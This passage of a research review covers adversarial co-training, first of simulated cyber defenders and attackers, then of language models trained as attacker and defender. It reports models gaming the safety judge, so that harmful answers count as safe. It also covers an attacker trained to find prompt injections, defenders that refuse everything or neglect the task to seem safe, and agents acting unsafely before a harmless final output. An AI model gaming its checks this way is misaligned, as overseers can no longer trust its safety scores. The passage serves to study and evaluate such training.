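The defenders trained against both attackers did better on average, but all four defenders usually lost. The best result was a 31% win rate against ransomware, and no defender won more than 4.6% of games against the spy. Galinkin and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated alarm system, which they set to detect 60% of attacks and raise false alarms 10% of the time. A better alarm system would probably have made the same network look more defensible.

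Even the ranking of the defenders depended on the summary statistic. The hierarchical defender had the best mean reward (383), but the other defender trained on both attackers had the best interquartile mean (−326). A win was worth 5,000 points before action penalties, so a few wins could lift the mean above zero. The interquartile mean leaves out all the wins of a defender that wins less than a quarter of the time.

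### What counts as a loss

Somebody also has to decide how bad each event is. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) gives the core of the scoring rule for CAGE Challenge 2 as

$$R = -0.1\,(h-1) - s,$$

where $h$ is the number of ordinary machines that the attacker fully controls and $s$ the number of servers. The penalties for restoring machines and for disruption come on top. A server therefore counts as much as ten ordinary machines.

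Such weights affect what a defender learns. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026), the defender with the highest benchmark reward protected the operational server but failed to defend the machines that mattered most for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

The best test of this problem outside a simulator is *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, by Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026). They trained defenders against scripted attackers in a simple simulation, then put the defenders in charge of a cyber range, a network of 37 virtual machines running real operating systems. An automated attack tool tried to break in for two hours. The defender could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network.

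An outside party rated each type of machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and gave the payroll server 2, 5 and 5. The defender lost 7 points per step for a break-in there, 5 for shutting the server down, and 2.5 for cutting it off. The table gives the average total penalty in tests with simulated office workers on the network, so lower numbers are better.

| Defender | Attacker that takes the shortest path | Attacker that explores |
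|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Responds to every alert by a fixed rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Trained with error-free alerts | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Trained with 1% errors in the alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Human operators | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the attacker that takes the shortest path, doing nothing beat every automated defender. Compared with doing nothing, the defender trained with alert errors reduced the penalty from break-ins by 1,228 points but added 4,157 points in lost availability. Break-ins would have to count about 3.4 times as much for this defender to be worth using. Against the exploring attacker, it reduced the break-in penalty by 7,843 points and added 5,565 in lost availability, so it would still be worth using if break-ins counted 29% less. Whether this defender is better than none therefore depends on the attacker and on how break-ins and lost availability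 are scored.

### What the defender sees, and for how long

The same experiment shows how much the alerts matter. In the simulation, an alert meant an attack, except that one defender trained with a 1% error rate. On the range, ordinary activity also set off alerts. For any one type of attack, the chance of a false alert in a 30-second step was 1.7% without the office workers and 3.3% with them.

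Against the shortest-path attacker, adding the workers roughly doubled the losses of the defender trained with error-free alerts, from 6,307 to 13,205. This defender kept shutting down or isolating machines that nobody had attacked. The defender trained with errors in its alerts waited more often and lost much less. Reacting to every alert is a sound policy in a simulation without false alerts, and longer training there would only have reinforced it.

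The length of an episode can also change the best defence. Suppose a defender loses 40 points for restoring a machine and 1 point for each step the attacker controls it. The best defender never restores the machine in a 30-step episode, but does so in a 100-step episode if the break-in comes early. This matters in practice because CAGE Challenge 2 evaluated defenders over 30, 50 and 100 steps. None of these episodes is long enough to include an intruder who waits for months before acting.

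### Attacks that the simulator leaves out

Training can't discover an action that the simulator leaves out, though it can correct for a wrong turn order or an unrealistic alarm if the researcher varies them. Suppose the owner of the two servers has a third, server C, worth 2, that the simulator omits. If co-training on A and B reaches equilibrium, it gives a loss of 3/4, no matter how long it runs or how many seeds the researcher tries. On the real system, the attacker hits C every time, and a defender that only guards A or B loses 2 per attack.

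Including C also changes the best defence. If the defender can guard C, the best policy is to guard A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time, for a loss of 1.2. This policy never guards B, whereas the defender in the simulated equilibrium guards B a quarter of the time.

In general, let $Y$ be the set of attacker policies that the simulator allows and $Y'$ a larger set that also includes the missing attacks. For any defender policy $x$,

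$$\max_{y\in Y} u(x,y)\;\le\;\max_{y\in Y'} u(x,y).$$

If the simulator omits an attack but is otherwise accurate, its worst loss is only a lower limit on the worst loss in reality. A good result for the defender therefore depends on the list of attacks being complete, as does the certificate for the five-machine network. Omitting one of the defender's options makes the system look harder to defend than it is.

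A successful attack doesn't have this problem, because it is a specific sequence of actions that a tester can try on a copy of the real network. If it works there, the weakness is real, even if the simulator is wrong in other ways. If it fails, the tester has learned something about the simulator. For example, the seekers that rode boxes in the hide-and-seek experiment were exploiting how the simulator handled movement.

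### New attacks on trained defenders

In an October 2026 study, Potteiger and colleagues tested what happens when attackers gain abilities that a defender has never faced. They added two attacker actions to CAGE Challenge 2. The first floods a machine with traffic, which can distract the defender but stops the attacker from making progress on that machine. The second is a stealthy exploit that the defender's monitoring detects 10% of the time instead of 95%.

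Nobody had written a good attack that used these actions, so the attacker had to learn one. Potteiger and colleagues froze the defender and trained attackers with PPO, rewarding them for progress through stages. Where flooding was available, the attacker first earned reward for flooding at least three machines, then for breaking into the middle subnet, reaching the operational server and disrupting it repeatedly. They trained each attacker four times, kept the most successful version and tested it for 1,000 episodes.

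They then retrained KEEP against the new attacker and the two scripted ones. The table shows KEEP's reward, then the share of steps in which the learned attacker disrupted the operational server.

| Attacker's actions | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −42.1 (0%) | −35.9 (0%) |
| With flooding | −392.4 (43%) | −21.3 (0%) |
| With stealthy exploit | −757.5 (71%) | −55.2 (8%) |
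| With both | −894.1 (63%) | −39.7 (0%) |

With the original actions, the learned attacker never disrupted the server. Adding one action let it do so in 43% or 71% of steps. A test limited to the original actions would not have revealed this.

The second defender, CardiffUni, had won the benchmark's competition. Both scripted attackers scored 0% against it. An attacker trained with the benchmark's own reward reached 3%, and one trained with rewards for progress reached 66% without any new actions. The weaker attackers had all the necessary moves but hadn't found the right sequence. When a defender holds out, the reason may therefore be either the attacker's list of actions or its training.

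Retraining KEEP worked well, and its scores against the scripted attackers fell by only 2 to 10 points. But Potteiger and colleagues report results only against attackers the retrained defender had already faced. The Go programs described earlier learned to stop a known attack but then lost to a new one, so the obvious next test would be to train a new attacker against the retrained KEEP.

The attackers also seem to have done worse than they could have. An attacker with both new actions should succeed at least as often as one with only the stealthy exploit, but the success rate fell from 71% with the exploit alone to 63% with both, perhaps because the reward made the attacker spend time on flooding first.

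### The same policy in another simulator

Running a policy in another simulator is one way to test how much it depends on the one it was trained in. This is difficult because simulators describe networks differently and offer different actions. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, translated each simulator's observations and actions into common stages of an attack, such as discovering a machine, exploiting it and stealing data. An attacker trained in the simulator CyberWheel could then play in others without further training.

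This attacker won 99.1% of episodes in CyberWheel and 47.4% in NetSecGame, a fairly similar simulator. An attacker choosing actions at random won only 0.2% in NetSecGame, so some of what the trained attacker had learned carried over. Saika and colleagues don't report how well an attacker trained in NetSecGame would do, which makes it hard to tell how much of the drop is due to NetSecGame being a harder game.

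They also trained a version with an additional neural network that makes observations from the two simulators look alike. This version won 60.5% in CyberWheel and 45.2% in NetSecGame. The first attacker was far better in CyberWheel, but the two were about equal in NetSecGame. In a third simulator, CyberBattleSim, the attacker without the additional network won none of its episodes, and the one with it won all 20.

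There is less evidence about real systems. Saika and colleagues compared the mix of actions chosen by translated attackers with that of an attacker on a network of virtual machines and containers. The mixes were similar, but similar choices don't guarantee a successful attack. The researchers leave a full test on such a network to future work.

### People as defenders

In many organisations, a person makes the final decision about defence, and people may not behave like trained programs. In *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026), 80 software and IT workers played against an attacker that learned through a neural-network form of Q-learning. In each of 40 rounds, the player picked one of six machines to protect and the attacker picked one to attack. Half of the players also saw forecasts based on the attacker's current policy.

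The forecasts made no measurable difference. Players with them protected 85.9% of the data on average, weighted by value, and players without them protected 85.3%. The measure leaves little room for a difference, because the attacker can compromise at most one machine per round. If the defender and attacker both picked at random, the defender would protect 1 − (1/6 × 5/6) = 86.1%.

People tended to choose the same machine again after a successful defence and switch after a failure, a habit not shared by the automated defenders that Aref and colleagues ran for comparison. After a success, people repeated their choice 36% of the time with forecasts and 27% without. After a failure, the figures were 13% and 8%. Picking at random would give 17%. An attacker that learned this pattern could exploit it, but training only against these automated defenders would not teach it.

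The attacker also changed over the course of the game, which the average over all rounds doesn't show. It moved at random about 66% of the time in the first ten rounds and 8% in the last ten. The automated defenders did better than the people in rounds 11 to 20, but the people did better in the last twenty. These gaps were small, and the players chose which version of the game to join, so the experiment can't establish whether people or programs defend better.

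In the cyber-range study, two of the five human operators faced the exploring attacker. Their average cost was 2,875, about a third of the best automated defender's, mainly because they ignored false alerts. An average from two people is uncertain, but it suggests that the best policy training finds for an automated defender may be a poor guide to how well a competent team could protect the same network.

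### Advice on building simulators

Hicks and colleagues divide the distance between a simulator and a real system into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network, with its users and attackers, and the real one. The modelling gap arises when a programmer turns that network into a learning task with observations, actions, time steps and rewards. A perfect copy of the network would close the first gap and leave the second open. Their main recommendations are:

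| Part of the game | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Actions | Match them to operations that real defenders can carry out, and check their effects on real software |
| Observations | Build them from logs and alerts, and leave out facts that no monitoring tool could supply |
| Timing | Let actions take different amounts of time and overlap; if players take turns, test how much the order matters |
| Horizon | Justify the length of an episode, and consider open-ended games for patient attackers |
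| Rewards | Use a few simple rewards tied to the goal |
| Attackers and users | Vary the attackers, let them learn where possible, and simulate realistic everyday activity |

Most of this advice comes from specialists' experience rather than controlled experiments, and it focuses on training a single defender. The advice on rewards has direct support from Bates and colleagues, who compared five reward functions over 25 training runs each on networks of 2 to 50 machines. The defenders that kept the most machines safe were trained with a reward of +1 when no machine was compromised and −1 when all were. They did better than defenders trained with a detailed list of penalties.

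Notes kept by Nyberg and colleagues show why checks on real software matter. Their first command for isolating a machine also blocked its alerts, so the defender could not see what happened there. The simulated office workers switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down. When the attack tool stopped working properly, the team at first credited the defenders. They discovered the fault only when a defender that did nothing scored just as well. Afterwards they began each day by running the attack tool with no defender.

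### When a simple model is enough

Hicks and colleagues advise researchers to begin with the smallest problem that keeps the essential decisions, and warn that a moderately detailed simulator can add complexity without matching the real network any better than a simple one. A small model may also be solvable exactly, which removes any doubt about whether training succeeded.

Simple models are most useful for comparing designs. If a simulator overstates the loss by $e_1$ for one design and by $e_2$ for another, it overstates the difference in loss by $e_1-e_2$, so even large errors don't affect the comparison if they are equal for both designs.

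The example with the missing server C shows this. Moving most of the data off server A lowers its worth from 3 to 1, which reduces the value of the two-server game from 0.75 to 0.5. In the full game, where the defender can also guard C, the same change reduces the value from 1.2 to 0.8. The two-server game understates the loss by more than a third both before and after the change, but it correctly predicts that the change reduces the loss by one third.

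If the defender can't guard C, the attacker takes 2 from C both before and after the change, so moving the data achieves nothing. The simple model still predicts a one-third improvement because it omits the attack on C.

A researcher comparing two layouts should therefore look for attacks that the model leaves out and that are easier in one layout than the other, or that would make the difference between the layouts irrelevant. Removing the VPN link from the five-machine network is a fairly safe case, since it adds nothing an attacker could use. Replacing the link with a remote-access service would be harder to judge, because the new service could have flaws that the model doesn't include.

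A small simulator needs little compute to run the comparison under both turn orders, with several attackers and with different weights for the losses. If the same layout does better each time, the researcher can build both layouts from virtual machines and replay the strongest attacks on each.

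## Language models trained as attacker and defender

In the network games, an attacker chooses from a short list of actions, and a researcher could compute the exact result for a five-machine network. A language model's action is a piece of text, and an attacker has too many possible prompts to list, so nobody can compute a best response, an equilibrium or the value of the game. It can also be unclear who won a round, because another model usually classifies the answer as harmful or harmless. Researchers still co-train language models, mainly to get a safer defender, and they face the same temptation to read a flat curve as proof of safety.

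### One round of training

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical round of training. The round starts with a short request that is either harmful or harmless. The attacker rewrites the request as a prompt, and the defender answers it. A separate model, the judge, then labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal. These labels determine the rewards that both roles learn from. In this study, a single model plays both roles under different instructions. It reasons before it writes, and neither role sees the other's reasoning.

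Half of the requests are harmless, because a defender that met only harmful prompts could win by refusing everything. The defender gains or loses $h$ points depending on whether its answer was harmless, and $c$ points depending on whether it was right to refuse or to answer:

| | Defender refuses | Defender answers harmlessly | Defender answers harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt judged harmful | $h+c$ | $h-c$ | $-h-c$ |
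| Prompt judged harmless | $h-c$ | $h+c$ | $-h+c$ |

The attacker receives the negative of these points, so it wins by getting the defender to give a harmful answer or refuse a harmless request.

### Why the rewards rarely cancel

The game described so far is zero-sum, but the full rewards are not. Liu and colleagues also reward the attacker for keeping the intent of the original request, since it could otherwise send the defender something unrelated. Both roles earn points for following the required format. Most studies of this kind also deduct points when a model's text drifts too far from what its original version would write, and the other player doesn't gain the points deducted.

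Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that a zero-sum reward would be a mistake here. An attacker rewarded whenever the defender does badly could win by making it produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. In their game, called AdvGame, the attacker is instead rewarded when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so neither side gains from gibberish.

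Helpfulness has the same effect in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The defender earns points for useful answers to harmless requests that reach it without passing through the attacker, and the attacker earns points for coherent prompts that follow the instructions it was given.

Paulus and colleagues show that their game has only one equilibrium, whereas different runs of a general-sum game may reach different ones. The defender receives the prompt before it answers, so its best answer to each prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends that prompt. The penalty for drifting rules out ties, so the defender has a single best policy. Given that policy, the attacker has a single best policy too. The argument assumes that a model can set the probability of every possible text separately, but in a neural network, a change that improves one answer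 can alter many others.

### The argument that a defender at equilibrium is safe

Liu and colleagues prove a theorem with a striking conclusion: at equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. The proof has four premises.

1. The game is zero-sum. An unsafe answer scores −1 for the defender, and a safe one scores between 0 and 1.
2. A plain refusal is always safe and scores 0.
3. The attacker can send any prompt.
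4. Neither player can gain by changing its policy alone.

Suppose that at equilibrium the defender answers some prompt unsafely. The attacker could send that prompt every time and lower the average score to −1, the minimum. At equilibrium the attacker can't gain by switching, so the average must already be −1. But then the defender could raise it to 0 by refusing everything, which contradicts the fourth premise.

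The proof assumes the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt, but language models usually pick their words partly at random. For a random defender, the same steps show only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. Suppose the attacker always sends a prompt for which refusing is the best option, and the defender refuses it. On some other prompt, the defender would give an unsafe answer, scored −1, half the time and an excellent safe answer, scored 1, the other half. The average there is 0, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to that prompt, and the defender gains nothing by improving an answer it never has to give. This is an equilibrium, even though the defender would answer the second prompt unsafely half the time. Scoring unsafe answers at −100 would limit that share to about 1%.

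The rewards used in training don't satisfy the first premise either. If $h$ and $c$ are equal, a harmful answer to a prompt that the judge considers harmless earns 0, the same as a refusal. So if the attacker disguises a harmful request well enough to fool the judge, the defender has no incentive to refuse rather than give a harmful answer, although a harmless answer would still earn more.

Liu and colleagues treat the extra rewards as limits on the permitted policies. The attacker must remain able to produce harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse harmless ones. They write that the theorem still applies unchanged, but the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the second limit forbids. Assuming that some permitted defender answers every prompt safely would repair the proof, but whether such a defender exists is a large part of what a developer wants to find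 out.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the theorem. "Safe" means that the judge classifies the answer as safe, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium.

### What the trained defenders achieve

Liu and colleagues trained five small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. By the end of training, each defender's answers to its own attacker were almost always harmless. They also tested the defenders with three attack methods that adapt their prompts to the target model. The table gives the attack success rate (the share of attempts that led to a harmful answer) before and after training.

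| Defender | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 88% → 62% | 30% → 15% | 52% → 45% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 88% → 80% | 31% → 19% | 56% → 34% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 76% → 66% | 22% → 11% | 17% → 11% |

Training helped in every case, but these defenders are far from answering every prompt safely. X-Teaming attacks over several turns of conversation, which the training game doesn't include, so its successes are weak evidence about whether the game reached an equilibrium. PAIR and AutoDAN find single prompts that the trained attacker could also have sent. Other judges scored these tests, so some of the successes may be disagreements between judges. The theorem's conclusion fails for the prompts behind the remaining successes.

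Co-training still has a clear advantage over training on a fixed set of attacks. Liu and colleagues' defender soon reached nearly perfect training scores against fixed attacks, but the 14-billion-parameter version then gave harmful answers to 51% of the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak, a standard test collection, compared with 37% for the co-trained version. Paulus and colleagues found a similar gap on the same collection. Their defender's rate of harmful answers was 17% when it trained against an attacker that didn't learn, and 9% when the attacker learned too.

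### Stable training and an unexplained disagreement

Researchers disagree about whether one popular algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works for co-training. GRPO has a model make several attempts at the same request and compares each attempt's reward $r$ with the others:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{r - \text{group average}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely. If all attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

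Paulus and colleagues found GRPO unstable. The defender's rewards fluctuated strongly and declined on validation prompts, so they preferred algorithms that learn from comparisons between two answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues got stable runs with GRPO. Their method, AdvGRPO, first trains the attacker alone, then switches between training the attacker and the defender every ten steps. It standardises each kind of reward separately before adding them up. In the main co-training run they show, the rewards levelled off after about 500 steps.

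Training stayed stable when Bullwinkel and colleagues removed any one of those three features, so no single one was necessary for stability. The two studies also used different judges and data, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might have fixed their version.

"Stable" here refers only to the defender's helpfulness, which held throughout. Its safety varied much more. Over three seeds, the full method's attack success rate on WildJailbreak averaged 21.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. By the earlier formula for one new run, a fourth run could fall anywhere from 0 to about 49%. Without the attacker's head start, the average rose to 32.1% and the standard deviation to 16.9 points. The gap between the averages is only about one standard error, so it is weak evidence for Bullwinkel and colleagues' view that the head start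 is especially important.

They give a plausible explanation for why it would matter. When both models start untrained, the defender soon dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. Nearly every attempt then earns the same reward, so GRPO, which learns from differences in reward between attempts, has little to learn from. This is the disengagement described earlier.

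### One attacker against many defenders

In July 2026, OpenAI described what it calls the largest documented safety training run for a language model. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker mainly to find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material a model reads while working, such as a web page or an email. In each round, the attacker receives a task in progress and a goal, and it may change one designated piece of that material. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. The attacker earns reward for reaching its goal, but nothing if the attack is invalid. The defender earns reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.

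In a smaller controlled run, the attack success rate repeatedly rose and fell. Wallace and colleagues explain the dips as moments when the defender had learned to block the current strategy and the attacker had not yet found the next one. The two models were probably not cycling through the same few strategies, which could produce a similar curve, because in a test with saved versions, later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly all versions of the defender. The defender's resistance to attacks outside its training also rose fairly steadily.

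Wallace and colleagues used several defenders because an attacker that faced only one often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They trained an early version of the attacker against nine frozen defenders and replayed each successful attack on the other eight. Many attacks worked well only on the defender they were meant for, so the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses. This skill is useful for testing new models, but it also means a defender's score depends on which other defenders its attacker trained against.

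OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, its latest model at the time. Wallace and colleagues don't describe GPT-5.6 as one of the defenders that learned alongside GPT-Red. They tested it on material kept out of its training:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, plus unfamiliar datasets and a whole unfamiliar domain (coding agents) | Resisted more than 50% in every group, and 89% in the best |
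| New attacks by GPT-Red in scenarios from a 2025 public competition | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Attacks that people wrote for that competition | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |

The first row is a demanding test, because GPT-5.6 had trained only on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks. But the first two rows use the same attacker that produced those training attacks, and the human attacks in the third row are a fixed set that can't adapt to a new model. Wallace and colleagues don't report training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6. In Go, attackers trained that way beat defenders that had held off all earlier attackers.

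GPT-Red's attacks work outside its training environment. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals against a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. This is solid evidence that the agent had a weakness, whether or not GPT-Red's training had settled.

### Defences that last one generation

Language models can also compete by writing programs. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (October 2026), Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues had coding agents write software that attacks or protects a simulated robot. After each generation, the agents saw the results and their opponents' code and revised their own programs. The models' weights never changed, so the agents adapted only through their programs and notes. They ran the experiment once with a self-driving car and once with a walking humanoid, each for eight generations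 with five attackers per generation.

The results for the car's defender worsened and recovered quickly between generations. In generation 2, all five matches timed out, which counts as a draw. The defender then added a program that could take over the driving, and in generation 3 the car reached its goal in all five matches. In generation 4, an attacker found a way to make the new program stand down, and that match ended in a collision. A study that stopped after generation 3 would have reported a perfect defence. Over all 40 matches, the car reached its goal 18 times, timed out 16 times and crashed 6 times.

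The humanoid experiment has controls that most co-training studies lack. Benaharon and colleagues ran the robot with no programs, with the defence alone, with each attack alone, and with both together. The robot always completed its walk when there was no attack, so the defences did no harm by themselves. Of the 40 attacks, 30 stopped an undefended robot. With the defence running, the robot completed only 11 of 90 walks against those 30 attacks.

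Ten attacks failed against the undefended robot. The published counts imply that, with the defence added, the robot completed 14 of 30 walks against those same attacks. Each attack had only one trial without the defence, so a few of the ten may have failed by luck. Still, the defence seems to have made some ineffective attacks effective, perhaps because its commands interfered with the robot under attack. Testing the defence or the attack alone would not have revealed this.

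### What a falling attack success rate can mean

Attacks may succeed less and less often during training because the defender has improved, because the attacker has narrowed its range of attacks, or because one of the models has learned to exploit the judge.

The clearest evidence of real improvement comes from code security, where running a program can replace a judge's opinion. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained attackers to hide a known type of weakness in a software change, and defenders to review the change. An attack counts only if the program still builds and passes its tests, and a prepared exploit works. The researchers warn that the defender's reward keeps rising when the attacker stops improving, so they measured progress against fixed opponents. Against the first version of the defender, the share of attacks that escaped detection rose from 19% to 37%.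 Against the first version of the attacker, the defender's accuracy rose from 62% to 89%, where guessing would give 50%. When the current versions competed, the attacker's success rate stayed around 14% with no clear trend, even though both sides had improved.

Most of the defender's skill was specific to the software it trained on. It was 87.0% accurate on new examples from the same application and 64.8% accurate on four unfamiliar applications. A defender trained against a frozen attacker scored 60.8% on the unfamiliar applications, so training against an attacker that adapted added only four percentage points.

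AdvGRPO's attackers increasingly relied on a few ways of framing a request. Two techniques for keeping a model's word choice varied failed to fix this, because an attacker can vary its words and still use the same strategy. The defender then did relatively badly on a standard collection of jailbreaks in other styles, where training reduced the attack success rate from 39% to 24%. On HarmBench, another standard collection, the rate fell from 19% to 5%.

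An attacker's tactics can stay more varied when the defender adapts too. Liu and colleagues sorted attacks into 35 known tactics. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used a single tactic, compared with at most 30% for any tactic when the two trained together. Counting tactics shows a loss of variety that the success rate doesn't measure.

**A gamed judge.** Let $p$ be the true share of harmful answers, $m$ the share of those that the judge misses, and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The measured attack success rate is then

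$$p(1-m) + (1-p)f.$$

Suppose 30% of the defender's answers are harmful, and the judge misses 5% of those but never flags a safe answer. The measured rate of harmful answers is then 28.5%. If the defender shifts to a style of harmful answer that the judge misses 90% of the time, the measured rate falls to 3%, even though 30% of the answers are still harmful. Training encourages this shift because a harmful answer that the judge misses earns the same reward as a safe one.

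A judge's ordinary errors also matter. Pahwa and colleagues compared judgements made by inspecting code with the results of running it. Inspection wrongly flagged 18.3% of the changes that could not be exploited and missed 4.6% of those that could. With such a judge, an attacker that hid no exploitable flaw would still appear to succeed 18.3% of the time.

Paulus and colleagues probably saw models game the judge. In one version, the judge scored each answer separately instead of choosing the better of two. Rewards on validation prompts looked better for both players, but attacks on the finished defender succeeded 31% of the time on WildJailbreak, up from 9%. The two versions used different judges for their reward curves, so comparing the curves was misleading.

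Attackers exploit judges as well. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often looked for ambiguous cases where an automatic check would count an innocent answer as a violation. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the defender no reward when it switched to another alphabet in reply to an English request, because such replies evaded the judge more easily.

The choice of judge also makes published rates hard to compare. On WildJailbreak, the same untrained Qwen2.5 model has an attack success rate of 70% in Paulus and colleagues' study and 86% in the other two. Paulus and colleagues had replaced the usual judge and asked the new one about harm rather than refusal. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their own 21% with AdvGame's 9%, which they took from that study. Their own results came from other judges, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

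The choice of what to judge matters as much as the judge's accuracy. In *AdvEvo-MARL*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained teams of three language-model agents to solve problems together under attack. The attack success rate counts only the team's final output. In one test with the smaller model, where the agents passed messages down a chain, training reduced harmful outputs from 11.9% to 6.9%, but the share of agents that behaved unsafely at some point hardly changed, from 36.1% to 35.6%. In another test, where all the agents could talk to each other, only 6.7% of final outputs were harmful, but half of the agents had behaved unsafely along the way. If such agents can send emails or delete files, they could still do harm before giving a harmless final answer.

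### Tests that separate the explanations

| Test | Defender improved | Attacker narrowed | Judge gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest attacker against the first defender | Succeeds at least as often as early attackers did | May succeed less, or only with one strategy | Unclear if the same judge scores the test |
| New or outside attackers against the latest defender | Mostly fail | Succeed with other strategies | Fail according to the training judge, succeed according to another |
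| A different judge on the same answers | Rate stays low | Rate stays low | Rate rises |

More than one explanation can be true, so a researcher needs all three tests. The third takes the least computing because it needs no new training and no new answers. Liu and colleagues trained one defender with the judge WildGuard and another with the judge Qwen3Guard, then scored both with WildGuard. On WildGuard's adversarial test prompts, it classified 30.3% of answers as harmful before training, 17.9% for the defender trained with WildGuard, and 15.6% for the one trained with Qwen3Guard. If the improvement had come from exploiting WildGuard, the defender trained with Qwen3Guard should have done worse than the one trained with WildGuard. Two judges can still make the same mistakes, so people should also check a sample of the answers.

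Pahwa and colleagues applied the second and third tests together in their work on jailbreaks. They trained with one judge and tested on unfamiliar prompts with two others. Attack success fell from 36.0% to 4.6% with one of these judges and from 37.1% to 5.3% with the other. Their attacker's success rate against a defender it had not trained with rose from 12.4% to 27.8%, so the low rate against their own defender was not due to a failing attacker.

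Running the code is more reliable than asking a judge, but each exploit that Pahwa and colleagues use confirms only the type of weakness it targets.

A defender can also lower the attack success rate by becoming less useful, so each of these tests should include harmless requests. Pan and colleagues usually compare each agent's reward with the average for its side. Without this comparison, the defenders' answers became about 13% shorter over the last 50 training steps, which they interpret as avoiding risk by neglecting the task. They also change the rewards halfway through training. Safety has twice the weight of the task in the first half and half its weight in the second, so a curve that levels off after the midpoint does so in a different game from the one in which training began.
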